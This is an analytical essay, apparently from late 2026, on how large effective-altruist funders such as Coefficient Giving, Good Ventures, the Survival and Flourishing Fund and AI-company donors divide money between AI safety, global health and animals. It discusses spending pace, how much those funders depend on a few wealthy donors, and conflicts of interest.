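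Coefficient Giving's evidence for AI safety is about whether the field grew. Its evidence for animals is mostly about whether companies changed their policies, and its evidence for health is about whether people's health improved. These are different stages between funding and final results, so a funder cannot compare the three claims as they stand.

### Whether weak feedback should cost a cause money

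Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about a smaller version of this question. Both Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing work, support giving more money to GiveWell. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants have some extra value because they balance the funder's riskier ones. Reid thinks the estimates of good per dollar already include everything that matters.

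Reid's view avoids counting a grant's chance of failure twice. An estimate of the good a grant does on average already allows for that chance, and lowering the estimate because nobody can prove the grant will work would count it again.

The estimated chance that a grant will succeed may be too high, and a funder with poor feedback will take longer to find out. Grantmakers choose the projects with the highest estimates, so they tend to choose ones whose estimates are too high. This error is likely to be bigger when there is less evidence. The comparison with GiveWell gives a rough measure of it, since the two teams' estimates differed by about 11% on GiveWell's grants and by a factor of three on grants for policy and research. Estimates for AI safety grants depend on more guesses than most of those, so they probably need a larger discount.

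Good feedback on one grant also improves later ones. A health funder can learn from a disappointing trial to stop paying for a treatment. An AI safety funder gets little feedback of this kind and could support the wrong line of research for ten years before discovering the mistake.

These are reasons to lower the estimates for AI safety, which may well reduce its share of funding. They don't justify a further cut for weak feedback alone. A funder that refused to spend heavily without proof of results would never prepare for a catastrophe that can happen only once. In the comparisons above, AI safety often stays ahead even when its estimate is divided by ten, but not if the chance of catastrophe is tiny or money can hardly affect it.

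The funder can also pay for better feedback. Critics could check whether other researchers reproduce a safety result, whether AI companies use it, and whether people who received training would have entered the field anyway. AI safety has no public evaluator like GiveWell to do this. A comment under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests this is because few people have the skills, critics would have to judge colleagues in a small field, and large funders can advise their own donors without opening their analysis to criticism. Manifund staff have helped write one public analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, but in April 2026 the organisation had no others in preparation. One percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year would be $10 million, more than Rethink Priorities' core budget of $7.5 million.

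## Deciding how fast to spend

A funder that could compare its grants perfectly would still have to decide when to make them. Money that a foundation keeps this year stays invested and may grow, and by next year its staff may know enough to choose better. But people who need help have to wait for it, some problems do irreversible damage, and other donors may fund the best projects first.

Timing also affects each cause's share of a year's grants. If a funder that gives equally to health and AI safety starts spending its health money twice as fast, health's share that year rises from half to two-thirds, even if the funder has reserved the same capital for both.

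### A fortune that grew faster than the giving

Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they can, but it keeps growing. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and still had about $21 billion, split roughly equally between Moskovitz's personal wealth and Good Ventures. They gave away about 3% of their wealth that year, while Good Ventures' available assets rose by roughly 50% in the two years to December 2025. At a 5% return, $21 billion would pay for grants of about $1.7 billion a year for 20 years, or $2.7 billion a year for ten. Tuna told Stanford PACS in 2026 that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", at which the money would eventually run out.

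She regrets waiting to fund work on lead poisoning. Her advisers identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but were slow to act, partly because they chose to wait for more data. Lead harms children's brains irreversibly, so a larger grant a few years later can't undo the harm to children who have already been poisoned.

Open Philanthropy's earlier attempt to speed up its health giving ended badly. In November 2021 it allocated $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for that year and tentatively planned $500 million for each of the next two. GiveWell was aiming to direct $1 billion a year by 2025. It expected to hold some of the 2021 money for better uses later. The expected amount was about $110 million, according to Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021), but GiveWell held about $20 million.

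Then the stock market fell, and Open Philanthropy had less to spend. It cut its planned funding from $500 million to $350 million, even though GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of strong opportunities in 2022, well above the $430 million that Open Philanthropy (2022) had expected. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy promised just $300 million over three years. GiveWell's grants for 2025 came to less than half of its $1 billion target.

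### From $175 million to $1 billion and beyond

| Announced | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations | Funding bar for global health and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | $350M for 2022 | about 1,000x |
| October 2023 | $300M over three years | about 2,100x |
| December 2025 | $175M for 2026 | about 2,000x |
| July 2026 | $1B for 2026 | about 1,000x |
| November 2026 | $1.5B for 2027, and $2B over 2027 and 2028 for malaria | no new figure |

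The $175 million was good news for GiveWell, which had not expected the support to continue past 2025 (GiveWell, 2025). Coefficient Giving gave more because Good Ventures had more money and wanted to spend it faster. Coefficient Giving thought, though, that practical limits would probably keep GiveWell from using the full $175 million in 2026.

Seven months later Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion. That was more than twice what it had approved in 2025 for people and farm animals together, which its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts at over $400 million. It ranked three reasons for spending faster. The most important was that it expected much more money later, from Good Ventures and other donors. The rapid advance of AI was "a secondary factor". The third was that Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient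 Giving now deferred to that wish more because it expected the extra money.

Lowering the bar from about 2,000x to 1,000x let staff approve health grants that do half as much good per dollar as the weakest ones they had previously accepted. GiveWell received so much of the increase because Coefficient Giving thinks returns diminish more slowly there than in its own health work. Delivering vaccines or bed nets to another region is easier than doubling the size of an advocacy campaign or a research field. Raising or lowering the bar therefore changes spending more at GiveWell than in Coefficient Giving's own health work, which helps explain why GiveWell's allocation has swung so widely since 2021.

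GiveWell had been preparing to handle more money, and its research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years. It estimates that lowering its own threshold from 8x to 6x may allow about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made.

Coefficient Giving had described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. Four months later, on 30 November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* enough new money to bring the three-year total to $4.5 billion. If GiveWell spends the malaria money evenly over two years, its recommendations will receive $2.5 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2027, and AI safety would need the same amount to keep up.

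Much less of the 2026 money had gone out by then. Reid reports 30 grants so far that year on GiveWell's recommendation, totalling about $373 million. The $1 billion forecast for AI safety counts grants to particular organisations, while the $1 billion for GiveWell is an allocation for grants that GiveWell may not have chosen yet. If only the GiveWell grants made by the end of November are counted, Coefficient Giving's estimated 2026 total falls from $2.4 billion to about $1.8 billion, and AI safety's share rises from about 42% to about 56%. December grants could lower that share, but AI safety may still have received most of the money Coefficient Giving granted in 2026.

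### Spending before other donors arrive

The main argument for spending quickly relies on diminishing returns. If a field gets little money one year and a lot the next, donors leave excellent projects unfunded in the first year and pay for weaker ones in the second. They would do more good by keeping the total steady. So a funder with cash available should spend early if it expects others to give later.

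Suppose a health funder has $2 billion to spend over two years, and other donors will add $1 billion in the second year. If the funder spends $1 billion each year, the field gets $1 billion in the first year and $2 billion in the second. If it spends $1.5 billion in the first year and $0.5 billion in the second, the field gets $1.5 billion each year.

Small donors can use the same reasoning. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the non-profit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that a dollar is worth more now than later if a lot of money will soon reach the charities a donor cares about. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he planned to donate accordingly.

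Coefficient Giving also wants its grantees to grow before the new money comes, because they need time to hire, plan and move into new regions. It makes this argument for AI safety and biosecurity as well as health, and says that resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years. In September 2026 it invited proposals for new health funds, each with one manager responsible for solving a particular problem. It offered $200,000 to $10 million to plan a fund and $10 million to $50 million or more to run one, and it favoured funds that could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors.

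Filling today's gaps and building capacity don't always call for the same grants. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for about 90 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where ten of the 26 provinces had no funding for the next round of campaigns. GiveWell estimates that the nets will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Coefficient Giving (2026) says they will go out between 2027 and 2029, so the early decision gave the charity time to plan but didn't provide nets in 2026. The new malaria money is more clearly meant to build capacity. GiveWell will start by working with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, to create a channel that future donors can use too.

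Health charities may not be able to grow this fast without lowering their standards. In the post *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, the chief executive of Fortify Health, a GiveWell-funded charity that adds iron to wheat flour in India, welcomes the money but warns that a funder in a hurry will favour large international charities because they can accept money quickly. Small groups with new ideas may then lose grants and staff. Checking results also takes time. For example, blood tests can take up to a year to show whether fortified flour is reducing anaemia.

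In the comments under the post, a GiveWell employee recalled that many people had expected GiveWell's grants to reach a limit of $500–600 million in 2026, but that GiveWell quickly found more opportunities once it expected more money. A sceptic replied that GiveWell had granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and said they wouldn't bet on it doing better in 2026. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had used just over a third of its 2026 allocation. That supports the sceptic's doubt about speed, but it doesn't show that good programmes have run out, since many may still be waiting to be investigated.

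### What short AI timelines do to both budgets

The argument for spending quickly on AI safety is that research on how to control a powerful system is most useful before anyone builds it, so money that arrives afterwards may be too late. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than she used to, because of rapid progress in AI's abilities, its growing use for autonomous programming, AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of it. She remains uncertain, and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if the technology takes much longer.

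Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid. Money saved to buy malaria nets in 2040 might then do little good, so a funder should spend more of it while children still need the nets.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that transformative AI arrives and makes further health aid unnecessary. A dollar saved for a year has a 90% chance of still being needed, so it would have to grow by about 11% for waiting to break even. Over five years the chance falls to 59%, and the dollar would have to grow by about 69%. The same calculation applies to AI safety if the 10% is the yearly chance that the money comes too late.

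The health argument needs a stronger assumption, though, because a richer world reduces the need for aid only if the wealth reaches the people who now depend on it. Governments and donors already have enough money to prevent many child deaths from malaria but haven't done so. If the gains from AI stay mostly in rich countries, donors will have more to give and poor countries will still need it, which would make saving more attractive.

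Berger and Reid disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and they call its implications for health work "more nuanced". They still treated the prospect of transformative AI as a reason to spend a "fixed pot" of health money faster. Greater concern about AI therefore helped to raise the health budget for 2026. It brought health spending forward without requiring anyone to decide that health deserved a larger share of the fortune overall.

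AI probably had a modest effect on the health decision. It ranked second among the reasons given in July. In November, Reid wrote that the reasoning behind the $3.5 billion was largely the same, but he left AI out of his reasons for the pace and said the increase came mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster. That wish had ranked only third in July, so the published reasons don't reliably show how much each one mattered.

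Short timelines don't mean that funders should spend the whole AI safety budget in a year or two. One Coefficient Giving team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams plan for a range of dates, which is sensible because nobody knows when it will arrive and some experiments will be more productive with better models.

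Tuna describes a similar combination of concerns. Global health was her main concern for most of her time in philanthropy, and she came to feel that AI was urgent only as she watched the technology improve. She says she feels no less urgency about health now, particularly since large institutions have withdrawn from the field.

### Whether the $1 billion should have gone elsewhere

Some effective altruists thought the July decision was a mistake. One critic on the EA Forum argued that over ten years, donations to AI safety, biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology or new farming technology would probably do much more good than donations to global health. Another participant replied that Coefficient Giving had far more than $1 billion to give, so the grant didn't necessarily reduce spending on those causes. Moskovitz also confirmed that budgets were rising sharply in every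 category in 2026. The critic had assumed the other causes would lose money, and was much less opposed after learning of the increases.

Coefficient Giving's own figures for AI safety and biosecurity support the reply, but they don't fully answer the critic. A funder can increase spending on every cause and still spend too much on one of them, and money spent on vaccines in 2026 won't be available for AI research in 2028.

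Coefficient Giving could hardly have spent another $825 million on AI safety that year, because it was already short of staff to find and judge grants. The realistic alternative was to save the money for later AI safety grants. If transformative AI is only a few years away, much of that money might arrive too late to help. If it is further off, the other donors Coefficient Giving expects may have filled many of the funding gaps by then. The critic's case is therefore strongest if the staff shortage ends soon and the new donors neglect AI safety.

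This reply also depends on Coefficient Giving's policy of setting aside money for each worldview. A funder that put everything into its best guess might still save the health money for AI, even with a high risk that the money would come too late.

### If the money does not arrive

Much of the expected money depends on the value of AI companies, and Coefficient Giving says it is quite possible that the money won't materialise. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the amount for health as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that owners will soon give away, and the share of those gifts that will go to health. If each number turns out to be half what the staff expect, health will get an eighth of the expected amount. A reader of the Fortify Health post asked why Coefficient Giving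 was so confident. Another guessed that insiders had private information, which outsiders can't check.

Coefficient Giving defends the decision partly by saying that future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as it is to be low or zero. But these possibilities don't cancel out, because when returns diminish, an extra dollar is worth much more in a year when other donors give nothing than in a year when they give twice the expected amount.

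The example of the funder with $2 billion shows how much this matters. Suppose, as Karnofsky guessed, that ten times the money does only twice as much good. If the other donors will definitely bring $1 billion next year, the funder should spend $1.5 billion now. If they are equally likely to bring nothing or $2 billion, the average is the same, but the best amount *s* to spend now, in billions, is the one at which the last dollar is expected to do equal good in both years:

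*s*^(−0.699) = ½ × [(2 − *s*)^(−0.699) + (4 − *s*)^(−0.699)]

This gives about $1.25 billion. The funder would spend $1 billion now if it expected no outside money, so the expected money still justifies spending faster, but the uncertainty makes the increase half what it would be based on the average forecast alone. Coefficient Giving hasn't published the model behind its budget, so outsiders can't tell whether it made a similar allowance for uncertainty.

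By the same formula, the funder that spends $1.5 billion now and then gets no help does only about 3% less good over the two years than if it had split the money evenly. The early grants still save lives. The formula leaves out the damage to organisations that have hired staff and promised programmes expecting more money to follow. A charity that doubles in size and then has to shrink may lose experienced people, and a country may have to cancel the second round of a campaign. AI safety groups that have raised salaries and bought more computing time would face the same problem, with fewer other donors to turn to.

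The two arguments for speed could also fail together. The value of AI companies might well collapse after news that AI progress was slowing. Donors would then have less money just as Coefficient Giving learned that health aid would be needed for longer and that AI safety researchers had more time. Coefficient Giving would then wish it had saved more for both causes.

Coefficient Giving says it would rather act on today's information and correct its course later, as it did with the 2022 cut. GiveWell's allocation responds more to changes in the bar than any other part of the budget. A shortfall could therefore reduce health spending more sharply than AI safety spending, raising AI safety's share even if the field received no additional grants. The $3.5 billion promised in November makes this less likely before 2029, provided Coefficient Giving keeps the commitment, which is much larger than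 the tentative plan it abandoned in 2022.

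## Depending on a few large donors

Tuna and Moskovitz still supply about four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's money. A change in their priorities can therefore shift AI safety's share more than any new cost-effectiveness estimate, even though Coefficient Giving can publish funding bars and explain its worldviews.

Comparing them with Jaan Tallinn shows how much AI safety funding depends on who the donor is. In 2025 AI safety received up to 35% of Coefficient Giving's money, but about 86% of the money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. If Coefficient Giving had divided its roughly $1 billion the way Tallinn's fund did, AI safety would have received about $860 million instead of $351 million. The field would have lost only about $17 million if Tallinn's fund had used Coefficient Giving's split.

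### The final say at Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan left the final decision on how to divide the capital to the funders of Good Ventures. The funders almost never refuse a grant that staff have approved, but this is weak evidence that the staff are in control, because staff learn what the funders will pay for and stop proposing anything else.

Open Philanthropy recommends grants but does not "ultimately control" the couple's money, Berger wrote in a passage that a reader quotes in *An update from Good Ventures*, an EA Forum thread Berger opened in 2024. In the early days, he wrote, getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna. The couple's involvement later rose and fell, and by 2024 some decisions that staff had recently made alone reflected the couple's views. The reader had asked Berger for concrete examples three months earlier and had received no answer.

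Another participant had met people who treated Open Philanthropy's split between causes as a research finding and planned their own giving or careers around it. He thought the organisation should say more often that many of its high-level judgements reflect the private opinions of Tuna, Moskovitz and a few executives.

### The 2024 withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small areas within its existing causes and, by default, not to enter new causes in the near term. It said the areas it was dropping made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures supplied about 85% of the roughly $650 million that Open Philanthropy directed that year, so the cuts came to at most $28 million a year. Good Ventures said that it, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it was very likely giving up significant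 chances to do good.

It didn't say which areas it was leaving, and Berger's post mentioned only research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. People in the thread added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and some work on gene editing. In early 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, published a longer list for AI. It included many Republican-leaning think tanks, groups connected with the rationalist community around LessWrong, and many think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem influenced by an American funder.

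The official reason was a shortage of time. Good Ventures had expanded quickly, and each new area took more of its leaders' attention than they had planned. Moskovitz explained more fully in the thread that energy, attention and political influence were more limited than money, and that he found it harder to spend them on work he only half believed in. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it should receive money that could help chickens, cows or pigs.

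He thought research on digital minds was worth funding but wanted somebody else to pay for it. He worried that the research encouraged people to believe AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He also didn't want to find that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. Many readers concluded that he was avoiding bad publicity, but he objected that this description was too narrow.

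Giving the money to an intermediary wouldn't have solved Moskovitz's problem. He had once proposed this, and his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he said people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He hadn't voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin.

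Moskovitz also wrote that he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement, because he had disagreed with the results of its grants too often. A donor who doesn't fully trust his advisers will overrule them in some areas, even if their estimates are good. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to his organisation on this decision and that staff would face somewhat tighter limits. He accepted that a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants might now be out of reach, but wouldn't call the change huge.

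The withdrawal probably had little effect on the split between causes. The budget for farm animals stayed the same, with money for shrimp moving to other animal work, and some of the areas that lost money were part of AI safety. The withdrawal did change which AI safety work Good Ventures would support. It cut off some AI groups but may have helped others, since Moskovitz said AI safety deserved more of the couple's limited attention.

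### What happened to the grantees

Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. A contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reported that another foundation, the Navigation Fund, had promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. Its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. The contributor believed that Rethink Priorities had also lost significant money for research on digital minds, but called this speculative.

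Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also lost its support. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, cited "a shifting funding landscape" and asked the public for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months. Open Philanthropy had begun to separate from Lightcone before 2024. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* describes $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

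Habryka called the new policy a blacklist. He argued that Lightcone still worked on AI safety and that Good Ventures could have judged it by its results without approving of the community around it. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to use "broad strokes". He had first tried smaller cuts but couldn't predict which grants he would later regret.

Habryka was arguing for his own funding, but the problem he described was real. A funder who quickly drops a whole community, without examining each project, will drop some good projects too. Moskovitz accepted this, and also acknowledged that his decisions had made other people more cautious about what they proposed, which he hadn't intended.

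Good Ventures partly reversed its policy on 1 October 2025. According to Open Philanthropy's update in the 2024 thread, Good Ventures would again consider research on digital minds, and look case by case at right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. Grantees had gone without this support for more than a year, and a small organisation can lose its staff in that time.

### How Tallinn's fund chooses

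Tallinn has supported work on AI risk since the days of the Singularity Institute, and his fund still reflects his concerns. It doesn't leave him to pick each grantee alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a procedure with 12 outside evaluators, called recommenders:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good each further dollar would do for every applicant.
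2. Tallinn estimates how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct more of his money.
3. A program combines the two sets of estimates and simulates many ways of dividing the budget.
4. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

The recommenders therefore have real influence over which groups receive money, but Tallinn decides how much weight each of them has. In 2025 the fund ran a main track and two smaller ones, on AI's effects on freedom and on fairness. It expected recommenders to direct $2–4 million in each smaller track, but they directed about $14 million in the freedom track and $1.8 million in the fairness track. The total across all three tracks was $34.3 million, compared with an advance estimate of $10–20 million.

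Tallinn also has influence before the recommenders see an application. Almost every application they consider has first received a small "speculation grant". Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the people who approve these grants, and those people take Tallinn's priorities into account. For 2026 those priorities include liability laws for AI, speed limits on its development and ways to switch it off.

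The fund supported some of the groups that Good Ventures wouldn't. In 2025 it recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone and $1.6 million for MIRI. Much of this was in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too. Such pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the whole round. Matching gives a group a reason to find more donors, but if it can't find them, it doesn't get Tallinn's matching money either.

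In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20–40 million and to support a wider range of causes. It set aside $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which includes research on raising human intelligence. Together, these would take 30% of the budget. If none of that went to AI and the rest followed the 2025 pattern, AI's share would fall from 86% to about 60%. The fall will probably be smaller, because the organisers especially want projects that connect AI with climate change or animals, and they present self-enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI.

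### The collapse of FTX

For part of 2022, AI safety seemed to have another very large funder. The Future Fund, which drew its money from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By September it had committed about $160 million. It granted about $32 million for AI safety, roughly 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to the cause in all of 2023.

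When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, AI safety groups lost money it had promised them, and some had to return grants. One participant in a later forum discussion recalled that many people had left paid jobs to start AI safety organisations that year. When the money disappeared, more people were competing for roughly the old amount of funding. He guessed that hundreds might have made career decisions they later regretted, but nobody seems to have counted them.

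Health charities suffered much less from the bankruptcy because the Future Fund had concentrated on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy cut its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations by $150 million that year, a much larger sum, but GiveWell didn't have to ask charities to return old grants. It also raised money from the public, whereas AI safety had fewer other sources of funding.

While FTX was giving, Moskovitz had felt that the movement was gaining a variety of funders. After FTX collapsed, he wrote, he became "quite fixated" on finding other funders. Having a second large foundation in the movement hadn't protected his reputation, since outsiders now took him for another follower of Bankman-Fried.

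Open Philanthropy started looking harder for other donors, partly because of FTX. Another reason, according to Berger, was that Good Ventures was approaching its spend-down rate. Coefficient Giving says the team that works with outside donors grew from two people to ten in 2025. Some people who had discouraged *earning to give* (taking a well-paid job to donate) also changed their minds after 2022.

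Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had helped create the dependence. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which he designed so that donors besides Tallinn could use it. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged both projects and declined to pay for developing Lightspeed. One reader replied that it made sense for Tallinn to pay for systems that distributed his money. Moskovitz partly agreed with Habryka and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time.

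The two men have since found a way to work together. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which uses the same kind of procedure as Tallinn's fund. It aims to run four funding rounds a year and expects to give about $20 million in 2026. Its first backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so although AI safety groups have another place to apply, they still depend on the existing donors.

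### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The next large donors will probably be people who built AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were among the researchers Karnofsky relied on for his 2016 forecast.

| Source | Sum | Where the figure comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $37.8 billion | Transformer's calculation, from stakes of about 1.8% each and a company valuation of $380 billion | Pledges with no legal force |
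| Anthropic's staff | Possibly billions more | Share pledges that Transformer reported, which the company has promised to match | Depends on the share price |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion for all causes in 2026 | The foundation's own plan | About $130 million granted by the summer |
| Longview | $177 million in the first half of 2026 | The rise in the running total on its website | Already directed to grantees |

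Anthropic's valuation has risen a great deal since Transformer's calculation. At the $1.5 trillion that Jacobin reported for the share offering in November 2026, the founders' pledges would be worth about $150 billion if their percentage stakes haven't shrunk. Spending 5% of that in a year would come to $7.5 billion, more than twice what the whole movement was likely to give in 2026.

Little of this is available yet. Founders and staff usually have to wait some months after an offering before they can sell, and the price may fall before then. The pledges don't oblige them to give to AI safety or to effective altruist causes. Donors can also put shares in a donor-advised fund, which commits the money to charity but sets no date for granting it. In the spring, an Anthropic employee warned forum readers not to make hard-to-reverse career decisions based on an offering that might not happen.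 The offering has since gone ahead, but the advice still applies to decisions that depend on the donations.

Longview's growth shows that new donors are already giving. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double the year before, and nearly three times that amount in the first half of 2026. Because the donors it advises can make different choices, its money depends less on one person's taste. In November 2025, however, it had only six people judging AI grants.

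The OpenAI Foundation could become larger than all of these. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. Its causes include life sciences, AI's economic impact and "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience work. Jacob Trefethen, who leads life sciences, came from Coefficient Giving. His appointment made one forum participant hopeful about how the foundation would spend its health money.

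### When AI companies' wealth pays for their critics

AI safety groups study whether companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are acting safely, and some campaign for laws that would restrict them. Donors whose wealth comes from these companies therefore have a conflict of interest, even if they plan to give all of it away.

Suppose a founder still holds $5 billion of her company's shares, which she plans to give to charity. She considers a $10 million grant to a campaign for stricter rules, and expects the rules to lower the company's value by 1%. The campaign would cost her other charities $60 million, made up of the grant and a $50 million loss in the value of her shares. She might still decide that the rules were worth it, but she would need to judge the danger from her own company fairly, which can be hard because founders tend to believe in what they have built.

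One forum critic feared that Anthropic's money would go overwhelmingly to technical research and leave out people who want to stop the development of superhuman AI. He expected researchers who depended on the money to reassure the public while the companies kept racing. The writer he was replying to broadly agreed that the money would favour technical work, but thought this research was still worth doing.

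The grants that would test this prediction have mostly not been made yet. Anthropic's founders could plausibly favour technical research because they have spent their careers on it. The effect on campaigners would be the same even if the founders had no wish to protect the company. But technical research can also embarrass a company, because an outside group that can show a model misbehaving gives regulators better evidence than a campaign slogan does.

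Older donors have this conflict too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures also took part. So three funders that AI safety groups might approach separately have all invested in the same company. Coefficient Giving also expects much of its future money to come from AI wealth.

People have proposed several safeguards. A legally binding pledge would stop a donor from changing her mind, and one forum participant suggested a project to arrange such pledges. But she would still have a reason to protect the company as long as she held its shares. Selling the shares early would remove that reason, but she would give up any later gains. Coefficient Giving has promised its own AI and biosecurity shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it won't keep the profits if those companies succeed, but the promise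 doesn't cover shares that its donors own.

Another proposal is an endowment, a single large gift to a legally independent organisation that then chooses its own grantees. Participants in the 2024 thread suggested that Good Ventures set one up. Moskovitz expected critics to blame him anyway, but said he might return to the idea if the movement couldn't find enough other donors. Habryka agreed about the blame but thought an endowment would still make funding more varied.

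For donors whose wealth comes from an AI company, a cash endowment would be the strongest safeguard, because they could no longer withdraw the money and its value would not depend on the company. If the endowment held Anthropic shares instead, donors still couldn't withdraw them, but their value would depend on Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation already has this problem, since it funds AI safety research while holding much of its wealth in OpenAI shares.

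### How the largest funder shapes the field

Todd estimated in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organisations received around 80% of their budgets from it. An organisation in that position can't easily ignore the funder's preferences. If it loses the grant, it may have to close, and other donors may wonder whether Good Ventures knows of a problem with the organisation.

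Independent studies of this influence are scarce. A researcher who reviewed the literature on funders in biosecurity, a related field, found only three such articles or papers from the previous seven years. Most of what outsiders know about funders' influence on AI safety comes from grant records, people who have won or lost funding, and the funders.

Good Ventures is a private foundation, so by law it can't pay for political campaigns and faces tight limits on funding lobbying. Individuals can pay for both. The post on Anthropic's money argued in 2026 that research groups had plenty of funding, while groups that lobby were still short of it. Total spending on AI safety doesn't show this difference.

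Politics may also have limited which groups received grants. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy had become very reluctant to fund anything on the American right. Another participant flatly denied this without giving evidence. Readers offered weak counterexamples, including a Norwegian think tank and a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform to a centre at the American Conservative Union, made three years before the policy changed. Habryka had the AI model o1-preview search the 2024 grants, and it found no clearly right-leaning American policy group, but he admitted that some of its answers weren't very good.

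The best evidence for his view comes from Open Philanthropy itself, which wrote in its October 2025 update that Good Ventures was "now open" to a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy. This implies that Good Ventures had been less open before. That matters because AI safety needs laws, and a field with few conservative groups will find it harder to persuade conservative lawmakers.

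Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that Good Ventures leaves gaps in AI safety funding. It has told other donors that the AI safety grants it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on the cause. The claim was partly meant to attract donations, but if the estimate is right, it also shows how much the couple's preferences reduce the impact of their giving, because a donor without their restrictions would have made those grants first.

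Habryka believed the restrictions could also discourage future donors. In his view, the movement's willingness to study strange questions had attracted Tallinn and two cryptocurrency billionaires, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. The Navigation Fund, created with McCaleb's money, later took over some of the insect work that Good Ventures had dropped. Moskovitz doubted that a more conventional movement would have put these donors off, and thought it might have attracted many more people.

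Having many funders also carries risks. A participant in the 2024 thread pointed out that a dominant funder can refuse to support projects that would damage everyone else, and that FTX had quickly funded some that did. With several funders, a reckless project can go ahead if any one of them funds it, but so can a good project that the largest funder has misjudged.

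## Explaining the split to donors

Tuna and Moskovitz can ask their advisers why the money goes where it does, but other donors have to rely on fund pages, appeals and newsletters. The organisations that publish these rarely recommend a split between causes. They usually offer a single cause or ask the donor to pick one, then argue for a particular fund within it. Over the years, their arguments for AI safety have come to depend less on the benefits to future generations and more on the benefits to people alive today.

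### What each organisation leaves to the donor

GiveWell has already chosen the cause, since it recommends only health and development programmes. In December 2025 it told donors that cuts in government aid had increased the need for their money, which would go to "the most cost-effective programs our research identifies". This is accurate, but GiveWell doesn't research AI safety or farm animals, so donors can't use the claim to compare bed nets with either.

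EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, lets donors choose a cause and has fund managers choose the grants. It runs the Long-Term Future Fund, among others, and in 2026 it launched the Transformative AI Fund, which works almost entirely on AI. The new fund's page includes reasons not to donate. It warns people who doubt that AI will be transformative or dangerous that "little of what we fund will look valuable to you". The warning concerns donors' beliefs about AI rather than how much they care about future people.

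Coefficient Giving has offered donors a similar choice since it turned its programmes into funds. On its home page, which the Longterm Wiki has copied, it tells philanthropists that their most important decision is "choosing which causes to support". They can pick a fund for AI, lead exposure, scientific research or one of several other causes.

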